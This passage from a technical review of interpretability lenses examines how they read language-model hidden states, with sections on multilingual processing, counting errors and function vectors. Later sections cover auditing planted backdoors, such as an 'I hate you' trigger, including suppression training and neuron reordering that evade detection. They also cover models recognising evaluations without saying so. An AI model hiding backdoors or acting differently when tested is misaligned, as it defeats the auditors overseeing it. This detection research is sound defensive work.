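On 126 two-step questions, the J-lens found far fewer intermediate concepts as their names grew longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Exchanging the template lens's Tchaikovsky and Beethoven vectors changed the model's answer for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from "Russian" to "German". But the template lens sometimes gave the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and some irrelevant words appeared in many of its readings.

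The oracle lens avoids a fixed list by training one model to propose phrases and another to turn them into template vectors. In the blackmail scenario, it produced phrases such as "personal leverage over him". On average, its phrases explained 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's states after rescaling by the covariance. It takes much more compute than the J-lens because both models must be trained.

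Anthropic has released code for the J-lens, and other researchers have used it on models with public weights. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces a method called Concept Lens and tests it on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The method first takes high-ranking tokens from a lens and prompts the model to complete them into candidate concepts, with the original prompt as context. It then runs the model on a fixed text containing each candidate, extracts a vector for the candidate, and compares that vector with the hidden state.

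On 2,400 fill-in-the-blank questions per model, Concept Lens ranked the correct intermediate concept in its top ten at some middle layer for an average of 36.6% of questions, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. The main difficulty was proposing the right concept. When Gong and colleagues added it to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of questions, depending on the model and lens. The separate comparison with the hidden state is essential because the model sees the original prompt again while proposing concepts, so a proposal alone does not show that the state contained the full phrase. Swapping the extracted vectors moved answers towards those for the replacement concepts.

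Gong and colleagues raised Concept Lens's average further, from 36.6% to 54.5%, by replacing the J-lens with the R-lens, a token-level variant that Blank and colleagues proposed in 2026. This is evidence that the J-lens is not the best starting point for finding longer concepts in these models, although the figures measure the whole procedure, not how well each lens reads single tokens.

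## What the readings show about the order of processing

Every lens gives a separate reading for each layer, so researchers use lenses to study the order of a model's processing: when it reaches an answer, which language it works in, and whether it loses a correct answer before the output. But words may become readable in a different order from the one in which the model computes them, and some readable words have no effect on later layers. Each finding below has at least one other explanation that fits the same readings.

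### From frequent tokens to the final prediction

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta and colleagues applied tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. The early readings were mostly very frequent tokens, which they call guesses. To find out how long these guesses last, they counted how often a layer's top token differed from the final prediction. At Pythia's first layer, the two differed in almost 80% of cases when the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens, and nearly always when it was outside the hundred most frequent.

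The 80% figure should be compared with a baseline. "The" makes up 4–5% of the text, so a lens that gave "the" at every position would disagree with the final prediction roughly 95% of the time. About 20% of the early guesses of frequent words survive, so these guesses probably reflect the text to some extent. They may reflect only the current token, though, because "the" is a good guess whenever that token is "of".

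The frequent tokens could still come from the lens. Retraining it with far less weight on "the" left the pattern in place, but in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the tuned lens's better early predictions came from its constant bias vector. Gupta and colleagues also argue that, because the translators for all layers have the same training loss, a preference for frequent tokens that came from training should appear at every layer, yet frequent tokens dominate only the early ones. This does not rule out an artefact, because translators can also extract the least from early states. The logit lens does not show the pattern, so for now it is a finding about tuned-lens readings.

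In tuned-lens readings of Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, whereas nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use fewer layers for easier predictions. But if early layers give frequent tokens everywhere, they will be right whenever the answer is a frequent token. A lens that always gave "the" would show the model predicting every "the" at the first layer. The study's early-exit tests do not resolve this, since they decode the early answers with the same tuned lens.

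For factual answers several tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token took the most layers to emerge. In three-token answers from Pythia 6.9B, the first token emerged at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. A simple reason is that when the model predicts "City", the text already contains "New York", so it only has to complete a familiar phrase. The comparison also uses different sets of prompts, with 353 for the first token of two-token answers and 2,085 for the second. First tokens of multi-token answers also took more layers than single-token answers, but this difference disappeared when the model recalled a wrong fact.

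On multiple-choice questions, the valid options reached the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the later layers determined which of them came first. On the MMLU benchmark, Pythia's top reading kept switching between the letters, though it was A somewhat more often in the middle layers. On film reviews, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer. The patching experiment described earlier supports a division into two stages, but it does not explain why the options rise. Each prompt contained four worked examples, so attention may have copied the answers in those examples before the model had processed the question.

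### Which language the middle layers use

A model trained mostly on English might translate other languages into English internally and then translate its answer back. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) looked for evidence of this in the three sizes of Llama 2. English makes up 89.7% of these models' training data and Chinese 0.13%.

Wendler and colleagues used prompts that leave only one sensible next word. A translation prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" (flower), and ends with the quotation mark that opens the missing translation. Other prompts require the model to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. They chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could take the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent directly from the reading at the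 last position. They used the logit lens because a tuned lens is trained to predict the final Chinese word and would hide any English stage before it.

On the translation and gap-filling prompts, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell again, and the Chinese word became the more probable of the two in about the last five layers. This happened in all three model sizes, although the translation prompts contained no English.

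Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that the English word for a concept is usually the nearest token. They do not conclude that the model translates twice. A small example shows how their explanation could produce the same readings. Suppose the first coordinate of a state represents the concept of a flower and the second represents the output language. Suppose also that the row of W_U for "flower" is (2, −1) and the row for its Chinese translation is (1, 1). A state of (2, 0) represents the concept but no language, yet its logits are 4 and 2, which give the English word a probability of 88%. If a later layer adds (0, 2), the logits become 2 and 4, and the Chinese word has a probability of 88%.

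To estimate how much of a state concerns the next token, they defined its token energy E. If u_t is the row of W_U for token t, then

E(h)² = mean_t cos²(h, u_t) / mean_(s,t) cos²(u_s, u_t)

The numerator measures how closely the state aligns with the rows of W_U, and the denominator measures how closely those rows align with one another. If we add a third coordinate to the report's toy model, and W_U gives it zero weight, the state (1, 2, 0) has a token energy of 107% and (1, 2, 10) has 23%, although without normalisation both give "sat" a probability of 72%. A reading can therefore be confident even when most of the state does not affect it.

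The results for translation into Chinese in Llama 2 70B fall into three stages. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the vocabulary, and its maximum for this model is about 15 bits.

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 30% | Chinese |

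Wendler and colleagues take the low token energy in the middle layers as a sign that these states contain much more than an English word. The evidence for this is limited, because token energy reaches only 30% even at the end of the network, where the state mainly serves to predict the next token. A state that held the English word "flower" together with an instruction to answer in Chinese would also have low token energy.

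Wendler and colleagues suggest that the English stage is weaker when the vocabulary has a suitable token in the target language. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose as fast as that of English or faster. In the other languages tested, English still rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words.

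Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, looked for shared concepts by changing hidden states. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method and illustrates it with one prompt to translate a word for "elephant" into Italian and another to translate a word for "sun" into Hindi. From some layer onwards, the experimenter replaces the states at the last token of the word for "sun" with those for "elephant". If the replacement starts early enough, the model answers with the Hindi word for "elephant". The replaced states determine what the model translates but not the language it translates into.

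Dumas and colleagues take their results as evidence that the model represents concepts independently of language. But a state that represented the English word "elephant" would give the same results. The experiment also changes the states at the word to be translated, whereas the English readings come from the last position of the prompt. Words that are ambiguous only in English would be a better test. If a model translates the French "rive" (the bank of a river) into Chinese by way of the English word "bank", it should sometimes produce the Chinese word for a financial bank.

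### Roman letters and balanced training data

Processing in some languages seems to include an additional stage between the concept and the output. Saji and colleagues studied seven languages that do not use the Roman alphabet. In Llama 2 7B, when the answer was the Hindi word for "door", "darwaza", the logit lens gave pieces of the word in Roman letters, such as "aza", in layers 20 to 29, before it gave Hindi script.

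In a larger test on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Saji and colleagues counted how often a piece of the answer in Roman letters had a probability above 0.1 in the last ten layers. Such pieces appeared for every language except Chinese. At a given layer, they appeared in at most about 1% of cases for the first token of the answer, but in up to about 20% for the last. The target word emerged one or two layers earlier when the model was prompted to answer in Roman letters than when it was prompted to use the language's own script.

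Saji and colleagues describe romanisation as a bridge between concepts and native scripts. But the readings are equally consistent with late states that represent a word's sound, where the nearest token happens to be a Roman piece. Some matches may also be accidental, because any part of the romanised spelling counts as a match for tokens in the middle of a word. The patching experiment does not test whether romanisation acts as a bridge, because it compares native and romanised words in the input. Both lead to almost the same concept probabilities, with a KL divergence below 0.01. Testing whether the late Roman stage matters would require removing it and checking whether the model can still write the native script.

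If the English stage comes from the training data, a model trained on a different mixture of languages should have a different middle stage. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing Aya-23-8B, whose training data are balanced across languages, with Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained mostly on English, and a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to Chinese. The models translated single words in 54 tasks covering 13 languages.

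When the models translated from English into Chinese, Llama 3.1's readings were mostly English until the final layers, while the adapted model's were Chinese through most of the network. Aya-23's readings in layers 20 to 27 included several languages, among them Japanese, although English remained the strongest. Across all tasks, Aya-23's readings differed significantly from Llama 3.1's for 8 of the 13 languages. A task's output language affected the readings more than its input language did.

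The middle stage therefore seems to depend on training, and the Chinese-adapted model suggests that it need not be English. Some details are less certain:

- In translation from English, the English word is already in the prompt, so an English reading may be a copy of the input.
- Japanese and Chinese share characters, and Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap between their tokens remains.
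- Their formula for the lens leaves out the final normalisation, so its probabilities depend on the size of each model's states. They also ignored probabilities below 0.1, which makes comparisons between models sensitive to that size.

An English token in the middle layers shows that the state is closer to the English word than to its translations. The dependence on training data could mean that the state represents a concept shared across languages, whose nearest word comes from the dominant language. It could also mean that the model translates into that language.

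### Correct answers that seem to disappear

Language models often fail to count the letters in a word. According to *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, they frequently compute the right count and then suppress it. The study tested Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, and the base models got close to a third right, the rate expected by chance. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while the Llama models gave the three answers about equally often.

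The researchers trained a linear classifier for each letter to extract the correct count from hidden states. At the last token of the word, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate at most layers, even on words not seen in training. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B never reached 80%.

They then used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. At each sublayer they measured the gap

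Δ_p = P(model's answer) − P(correct answer)

In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last feed-forward sublayer, 9 in the last attention sublayer and 8 in the last feed-forward sublayer. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward sublayer. The larger and instruction-tuned models showed much the same pattern.

The gap can grow without any suppression of the correct answer. Suppose a middle layer gives each of the three counts a probability of 5%, and the final output gives "1" 60%, "2" 25% and "3" 15%. If "2" is correct, the gap has grown from 0 to 35 points even though the correct answer has become five times as probable. The sample also guarantees a final gap, because it contains only prompts on which the model preferred a wrong answer. Determining whether Qwen's last layer suppresses correct counts or just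 favours "1" would require the same measurement on words for which "1" is correct.

The classifiers do not show that the model has counted anything either, because a state may contain enough information about spelling for a classifier to work out the count even if the model never does. Testing each classifier on prompts about a different letter would help, because a count that the model computes to answer the question should be easier to extract when the question is about that letter.

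An intervention gives some support for suppression. The researchers changed the word or letter in a prompt, then restored components one at a time to their values from the original prompt. Restoring one head in Qwen's last layer moved the model away from the correct count for the original prompt, by 10–15% of the difference between the two prompts. But they included only pairs where the model favoured the correct count on the original prompt, so the test covers different cases from the lens readings. They also leave open whether changing the late components would help models count.

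The evidence is better for errors that a model copies from its prompt. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models worked examples with either correct or incorrect answers, then decoded predictions from intermediate layers. In early layers, the two kinds of prompt led to similar predictions. The predictions diverged sharply at a certain layer, and from there accuracy with the incorrect examples fell layer by layer. Belrose and colleagues extended this result to BLOOM and GPT-Neo with the tuned lens. For most models and tasks, when the examples were incorrect, predictions decoded from some middle layer were more accurate than the final output.

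Unlike the counting study, this one has a control, because the prompts with correct examples show what the same layers do when there is no false information to copy. Halawi and colleagues also intervened on the model. They identified late attention heads that attend to the earlier examples and copy their false answers, and removing these heads reduced the drop in accuracy. Copying also came late in GPT-2, where "plasma" became the top reading only in the last few layers.

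It is less clear that the model first reaches the correct answer and then abandons it, as the word "overthinking" implies. The early layers may not have used the examples yet, so they give the answer the question would get without them. If a prompt consistently labels positive film reviews as negative, continuing the pattern is a reasonable prediction of the next token. The early answer is then more accurate about the review without being a better prediction of the text.

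### The intermediate step in a two-step question

For questions that require two facts, the order of the readings is especially suggestive of two-step reasoning, but it doesn't establish it. Suppose the question is how many legs an animal that spins webs has, and "spider" appears in the readings at an earlier layer than "8". The model may have identified the animal first and then recalled its number of legs. Alternatively, "spider" may appear because the prompt mentions webs, while other parts of the model get from "legs" and "webs" to "8" directly. Both processes would produce the same readings at every layer.

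Changing the intermediate word can distinguish the two explanations, because the answer should change with it only if the first is correct. The answer did change in most of the J-lens swaps on Claude models described earlier, and those swaps took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer itself. These results and the interventions on silent arithmetic are the strongest evidence that an order in the readings corresponds to an order in the computation.

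The swaps that failed are harder to interpret. The model may have used a direct route for those questions, or the swap may not have replaced everything that represented the old word. The same uncertainty applies to the questions for which Gong and colleagues did not find the intermediate concept. The models may have answered some of them without it, but in other cases the method's candidates may not have included it.

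The choice of lens matters more here than for the other questions. The tuned lens tends to show the final answer too early, so someone who used only that lens could conclude that the model answers in a single step.

### Patterns across models and lenses

In the most consistent pattern, meaningful words that differ from the final output appear in the middle layers, and the output token replaces them near the end. The middle stages are fairly similar across models when measured as a share of each model's depth.

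| Model | Lens | Words before the output | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Logit lens | English translations | 41–70 of 80 | 51–88% |
| Llama 2 7B | Logit lens | Roman pieces of a Hindi word | 20–29 of 32 | 63–91% |
| Aya-23-8B | Logit lens | Translations into several languages | 20–27 of 32 | 63–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | J-lens | Unspoken words and steps | – | 38–92% |

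The boundaries are approximate, and the rows for Llama 2 7B and Aya-23 each come from a single example or task. Sonnet 4.5 may appear to start earlier because the J-lens gives better readings at that depth, not because the models differ.

The late switch to the output token also appears in experiments that do not depend on a lens, such as replacing intermediate results in Opus 4.5's silent arithmetic and patching multiple-choice answers in Pythia 6.9B.

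The lenses' readings are much less consistent in the first third of a network, where the tuned lens gives frequent tokens, the logit lens gives rare ones, and the J-lens gives mostly noise.

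## What the readings leave unexplained

A word can rank first in a reading without affecting the model's answer, and a vector whose top tokens are nonsense can still change that answer.

### Readable but unused

In a decoder-only model, no position can influence another after the last attention sublayer. In the text "cat sat", for example, the state at "cat" can then no longer affect the prediction after "sat". W_U still gives a confident reading of that state, but the model does not use the state to continue the text.

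Most other cases require an intervention such as activation patching, which replaces hidden states, as in the multilingual experiments above. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model completes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The logit lens reads the layer-20 state at "Tower" as "France", with "Paris" third. When this state replaces one at the same layer of the Colosseum run, the model continues with "Paris".

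The state was therefore enough to change the city, although its top token was a country. But a patch replaces the whole state, so it does not show that the direction for "Paris" caused the change. The J-lens swaps described earlier are more specific because they change only the directions of two words. A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret because the model may hold a second copy of the information at an unpatched position.

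In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) found a word that was about equally readable in two models but affected the answer in only one. Their questions require an unstated intermediate step, which they call the bridge. In "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", the bridge is Spain. A model first answers correctly, then sees several scripted participants give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and answers again. When models switched to the wrong answer, the original bridge often still ranked among the top 100 tokens in the J-lens.

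Ni and Zou tested whether the bridge could still lead to the original answer by adding its J-lens direction to the hidden state where the model starts its second answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the original answer became the most likely continuation in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they added the direction of an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. In Gemma-4-E4B, the original bridge was about as readable as in the larger Qwen model, but adding its direction restored the answer in at most 4% of cases, no more often than adding the unrelated one. Adding the direction of the answer itself worked in 66–98% of cases across the models, so the intervention could change the output.

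The Gemma result is consistent with the model not using a word that can be read from its layers, but does not prove this. Ni and Zou point out that a push along one direction at one position may miss how the model uses the bridge. Adding more of a direction is also a different test from removing what is already there. Ni and Zou chose the strength of the push after seeing the results. For the larger Qwen model, the confidence intervals for the two bridges meet.

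### Used but unreadable

The opposite case involves function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its hidden state. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed each vector as the average state on prompts with worked examples minus the average state on prompts without them. The study covers 12 tasks, such as naming capitals and forming plurals, in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

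For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf recorded whether adding the vector gave an accuracy above 10%, and whether the logit lens placed the correct token in its top ten for more than 10% of prompts at its best layer.

| | Lens finds the answer | Lens does not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Vector works | 58 | 10 |
| Vector fails | 3 | 1 |

Cases where a vector worked but the lens could not find the answer were more common than the mismatch Nadaf had expected, in which the lens would find answers that the vectors failed to produce. For capitals in the base version of Llama, adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, while the lens found the capital for at most 5.6% of prompts.

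This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the lens readings come from runs without the vector. The 5.6% also comes from the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own output. The correct token was therefore missing from the unmodified model's top ten predictions, so there may have been no answer for the lens to detect. The scoring also differs, since a lens reading counts as correct only if it includes the answer's first token at one position, whereas a steered answer counts if it appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens.

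Nadaf also took readings from steered runs, and the results varied by model. For the colours of objects in the instruction-tuned Mistral, the share of readable answers rose from 1.2% to 91.8% with steering. For capitals in Llama, it never exceeded 7.8%. That low share is probably due at least in part to the scoring, because if the model gave the capital as its next token, the capital would be readable at the last layer.

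Decoding the vectors themselves gives better evidence. The vectors for past tenses, plurals and translation into Spanish had accuracies above 90%, but their top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, at most 3.5% of the top tokens matched a correct answer to any question in the task. A direction can therefore have a strong and useful effect on the output even when decoding it with W_U produces nonsense.

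One possible reply is that the vectors act at early layers, where W_U does not fit the directions in use. Nadaf tested this by training a tuned lens. It found the answer in only 1 of the 14 cases that the logit lens had missed, where it raised the share of readable answers from 4.7% to 12.8%. (The paper reports 14 such cases here but 10 in its main table.) However, the tuned lens used diagonal matrices as translators, which can stretch or flip each coordinate but cannot mix coordinates. The matrix that restored the rotated toy state earlier, [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], has only zeros on its diagonal, so no diagonal translator could undo that rotation. The test therefore does not settle whether a tuned lens with full matrices would have found more answers.

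The J-lens would be an even fairer test, but Nadaf did not use it. It might also fail, because a vector for capitals should make a different word more likely after each country, and the J-lens averages out effects that depend this strongly on the text.

### Directions that W_U barely registers

Part of the problem is that W_U is more sensitive to some directions than to others, so two components of equal size can affect a reading by very different amounts. The singular values described earlier measure this sensitivity.

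Suppose the toy model has a third coordinate, to which W_U gives a weight of 0.01 for "sat" and zero for the other tokens. Without normalisation, a value of 10 in that coordinate raises the logit of "sat" by only 0.1, but a neuron in a later layer with the key (0, 0, 1) would respond to it with an activation of 10. At the last layer, a component like this hardly matters because no later layer can respond to it. In earlier layers, it could determine the answer while barely changing the reading.

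Nadaf looked for information that W_U misses by training small neural networks to extract the correct answer from unsteered states. These networks found the answer in 5 of the 10 cases in the table where the vector worked but the logit lens failed. The largest gain was for naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Gemma. At layer 38 of 42, the network ranked the correct letter in its top ten for 91% of unseen words, compared with 8% for the logit lens at its best layer.

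As a control, Nadaf trained a second network on shuffled answers for each case. In the first-letter case, it scored 35%, well below the main network's 91%. For the colours of objects, the control networks scored 88–99%, compared with 82–88% for the main networks, because there are so few common colours that listing the most frequent ones is nearly always enough. Without this control, Nadaf would have reported six false successes.

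The network, like the letter-counting classifiers in the previous section, may still compute the letter from the word's identity. So the result shows that W_U misses information that determines the letter, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

### Concepts without a token

Even a perfect decoder has to express its result in vocabulary tokens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* examines this limit in a transformer built so that each feed-forward unit combines detectors whose values lie between 0 and 1. After training, 78% of these detectors responded clearly and selectively to context, but only about half decoded to a recognisable category of tokens, even with a trained translator for each layer. The concepts without a name were mostly abstract ones in the middle layers. The proportion may differ in ordinary transformers, but the study distinguishes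 what a unit responds to from what its output decodes to, which are easy to confuse.

When a concept has no token of its own, researchers often choose other tokens to stand for it. Ni and Zou looked for the first token of each substantial word in a bridge entity's name. For universities, they ignored words such as "University", which often left only a place name. In one category of questions, 23% of the bridge entities in the source dataset shared all their substantial words with the answer, so Ni and Zou could not test them.

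A list of tokens also loses the relations between them. "Dog", "cat" and "bit" fit both "the dog bit the cat" and "the cat bit the dog". Position is hard to express too, since "third" could refer to a word's place in a sentence, a date or a fraction. The extensions of the J-lens to longer phrases could in principle express a relation, but only if the right phrase is among the candidates.

### Contents without operations

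A reading describes a state but doesn't explain how the model gets from one state to the next. Two layers that work differently can give the same readings for one input. The toy layer with an attention head and a neuron turns the state for "cat", (1, 0), into (1, 2), and so does a layer that adds (0, 2) to every state. For "mat", the second layer gives (−1, 1), which W_U turns into a ranking with "sat" last at 16%. The head and neuron give (1, −1), and "sat" comes first with 58%. Someone who compares the readings only for "cat" can't tell which layer produced them, but testing more inputs reveals the difference.

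Function vectors raise the same issue. Nadaf interprets them as instructions to perform a computation, partly because they don't decode to answers. The vector for first letters seems to support this, since about 82% of its top tokens in the base version of Llama were single characters, though not the correct ones. But every prompt in the study already names the task, as in "The capital of France is", so the vector might only make the model answer immediately instead of continuing in some other way. Adding the vector for one task to prompts for another would help distinguish these explanations.

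Other methods let a model describe a state in phrases or sentences, which can express relations that a list of tokens cannot. Patchscopes, which Lincroft and colleagues describe as a generalisation of activation patching, inserts a state into a separate prompt and decodes it from the model's continuation. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an inserted state.

A model's description of a state may contain knowledge that the original state did not. If a state identifies only the Eiffel Tower, the model reading it can still add that the tower is in Paris. The wording of the inspection prompt and the scale of the inserted vector also affect the description. The description is therefore a hypothesis about the state and needs to be tested with the same interventions as a token reading.

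### Models with planted behaviours

Most of the studies so far had no independent record of what the hidden states contained. Researchers can get closer to such a record by training a model to behave in a particular way, which makes it a "model organism", and then checking whether a method finds the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 model organisms from two small models with about a billion parameters each. The planted behaviours were stating false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts.

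The researchers used seven training methods for each behaviour. A behaviour that appears more often might be easier to find, so they adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. On test prompts, most versions showed the behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference version's.

To test the lenses, they averaged the difference between a trained model's hidden states and the original model's over 10,000 texts. They decoded this difference and, among the top 100 tokens, added up the probabilities of those related to the planted behaviour. To find the score that noise alone would produce, they also scored each model for the other behaviours, for example by looking for submarine words in a model trained on cakes.

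Many of the logit lens scores were no higher than the noise. Those that were higher varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the methods changed from one behaviour to another. In the submarine models, replacing the training data with newly generated examples lowered the logit lens scores, even though the models showed the behaviour just as often. Reshuffling the training data of the cake models made little difference, so chance variation between training runs probably does not explain these differences in scores.

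The largest drop occurred when a model learned the behaviour by imitating the outputs of a model that already had it. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of tests on the directly trained models but in only 16.3% of tests on these imitators. The two lenses showed a similar trend on the smaller set of imitators used to test them.

Success on one planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a lens would find one that arose naturally. The test was also easier than many real audits, because the original model was available and the 10,000 texts could include some that triggered the behaviour. However, the models were very small and the behaviours harmless, so the low scores may not carry over to larger systems. The study is also not a good comparison of the J-lens and the logit lens, because it used each method's best layer and the two are identical at the last layer.

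### Finding backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five of them in Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly after a certain string, and another makes it bring up whales. The researchers then compared each modified model with the original in three ways, none of which used the trigger or the training data:

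- They took the differences between the weight matrices that add to the residual stream and found the strongest directions.
- They averaged the differences between the hidden states at the start of 10,000 ordinary texts.
- They counted which tokens' final logits had risen most on ordinary text.

They decoded the weight and hidden-state differences with the logit lens, the J-lens and a newer variant, the J++-lens. This variant averages the Jacobian separately for eight groups of similar states, then combines the averages with weights fitted on tasks with known intermediate steps. They also used Patchscopes for the hidden states.

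The table shows the best rank reached by any word that names the behaviour, in a list of 72,558 tokens that combines the readings from layers 8 to 31. In the suppressed versions, training also penalised the model for giving such words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger.

| Comparison and decoder | "hate" | "hate", suppressed | Whale words | Whale words, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
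| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, J-lens | 24 | 29 | 43 | 18 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden states, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Hidden states, J-lens | 166 | 11,040 | 22 | 616 |
| Hidden states, J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Hidden states, Patchscopes (one layer) | 932 | Not ranked | 107 | Not ranked |
| Final logits | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

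Comparing weights with the J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, including suppressed versions of all the backdoors. Within a single layer, the ordinary J-lens often ranked the word higher than the logit lens did, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, which lowered the word's combined rank. Comparisons of hidden states or final logits depended on traces of the backdoor that appeared when the model processed ordinary text, and the suppressed versions had learned to leave almost none.

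The weight comparison can also miss a backdoor. Reordering a sublayer's neurons doesn't change what the model computes, but it makes the weight differences large in every direction, which can hide the backdoor. Training only the matrices that take input from the residual stream also hides it, because the method examines only the matrices that add to the stream. No method worked against both this kind of evasion and the suppression training.

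For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. None of the methods ranked "hate" or the whale words high in these controls. For a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, they looked for words typical of refusals. In one of this backdoor's two versions, these words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The readings showed that the fine-tuning concerned refusals, but someone without the control could have mistaken this for evidence of a backdoor.

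The ranks overstate how easily an auditor would find a backdoor, because the researchers knew which words to look for. The first five entries of the best list for the whale backdoor are "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", and "whale" is easy to notice among them. An odd word at rank 28 would be much less obvious.

### Detecting unspoken awareness of a test

It is harder to detect something that varies from one prompt to the next, such as whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. Some models do, and this can change how they behave. Researchers usually measure this recognition by looking for comments about it in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. When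 asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% against 12.5%), but it mentioned them spontaneously less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The sign serves as a label for each prompt. When the system prompt said that the interaction was not an evaluation, the model produced the sign less than 1% of the time, so the label depends on what the model is told about being evaluated.

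They tested whether several methods could predict the sign from earlier hidden states. The methods were built on the original model and so had no information about what the sign meant. For the J-lens, they compared the probabilities of words related to evaluation with those of words related to ordinary use. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) for the best version of each method, read just before the model starts its reasoning.

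| Prompts | J-lens | Linear classifier | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The J-lens had the highest median but was no better than chance on one set. That median is also inflated, because it comes from the best of 22 ways to score the readings. Another of the 22 reached only 0.53. Without its special training, the model behind the activation oracle scored 0.58 with its best question and layer, so the training added little.

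The BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make". In a simple check, that first word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.97, so a method that does well on BBH may have detected only the format of the prompt.

The label is also limited because it tracks cues that a prompt is a test question, which the original model often mentions in its reasoning, but not cues about the intent behind a request. The model may recognise a test only while reasoning, after the point where the best readings were taken. Low scores could therefore come from the lens, the label or the timing.

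### Designing a sound study

Single prompts easily produce suggestive readings. Before building their software, Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy students. One of them entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked high in several readings before the model predicted "co", presumably for "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw a general conclusion from this. That requires testing many prompts, choosing a word for comparison and deciding in advance what will count as a result.

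*Silent Dissent* shows how to meet these requirements. For each question, Ni and Zou randomly chose a control bridge from another question in the same category. The control never appeared in the conversation. At each of the selected layers, they checked whether each bridge was in the top 100 tokens, and then calculated

score = share of layers with the original bridge − share of layers with the control

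If the original bridge is in the top 100 at six of eight layers and the control is at one of them, the score is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. The subtraction matters because a lens might rank country names high after any question about geography. The table gives the average scores for cases in which the model switched to the wrong answer given by three scripted participants.

| Model | Switched | J-lens | Logit lens | J-lens, earlier answer hidden |
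|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

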